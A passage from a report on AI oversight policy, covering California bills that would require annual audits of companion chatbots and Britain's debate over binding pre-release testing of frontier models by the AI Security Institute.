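Two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, came closer to the critics' demands. As of July 2026, the bills would have the attorney general set professional standards for auditors, require chatbot operators to undergo an audit every year, and let prosecutors receive information from the reports. These audits would cover products that people, some of them children, already use, which shows that legislators can make audits of AI in use compulsory.

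### Britain's position

British ministers still relied on voluntary access, and Ritchie urged a government led by Andy Burnham to keep Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Ritchie thought the simplest way would be to enforce the commitments most frontier companies had accepted at the 2024 Seoul summit, including testing before release and being open with the government about how they manage risks.

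Ritchie took seriously the objection that companies would tell the AI Security Institute less if a regulator could use the information against them. The proposed answer was to keep the two bodies separate and restrict what they could share, as Britain does in financial regulation. Ritchie considered the opposite danger just as serious. The companies now get a useful free service from the institute, but they may become less willing to share their models as the results become more alarming.

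On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. This was broader than what Labour had promised. Such a bill could cover the biased recruitment tools and unsafe apps that the institute does not test, but ministers had already spent more than a year on a broader bill without publishing one.

The interruption in access that autumn showed a limit on what any British law could do. Parliament could require companies to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain, but an American company would then have to choose between obeying that law and complying with the White House's request. The US government had already barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, and Ritchie noted that Britain had no say in the decision and no similar power.
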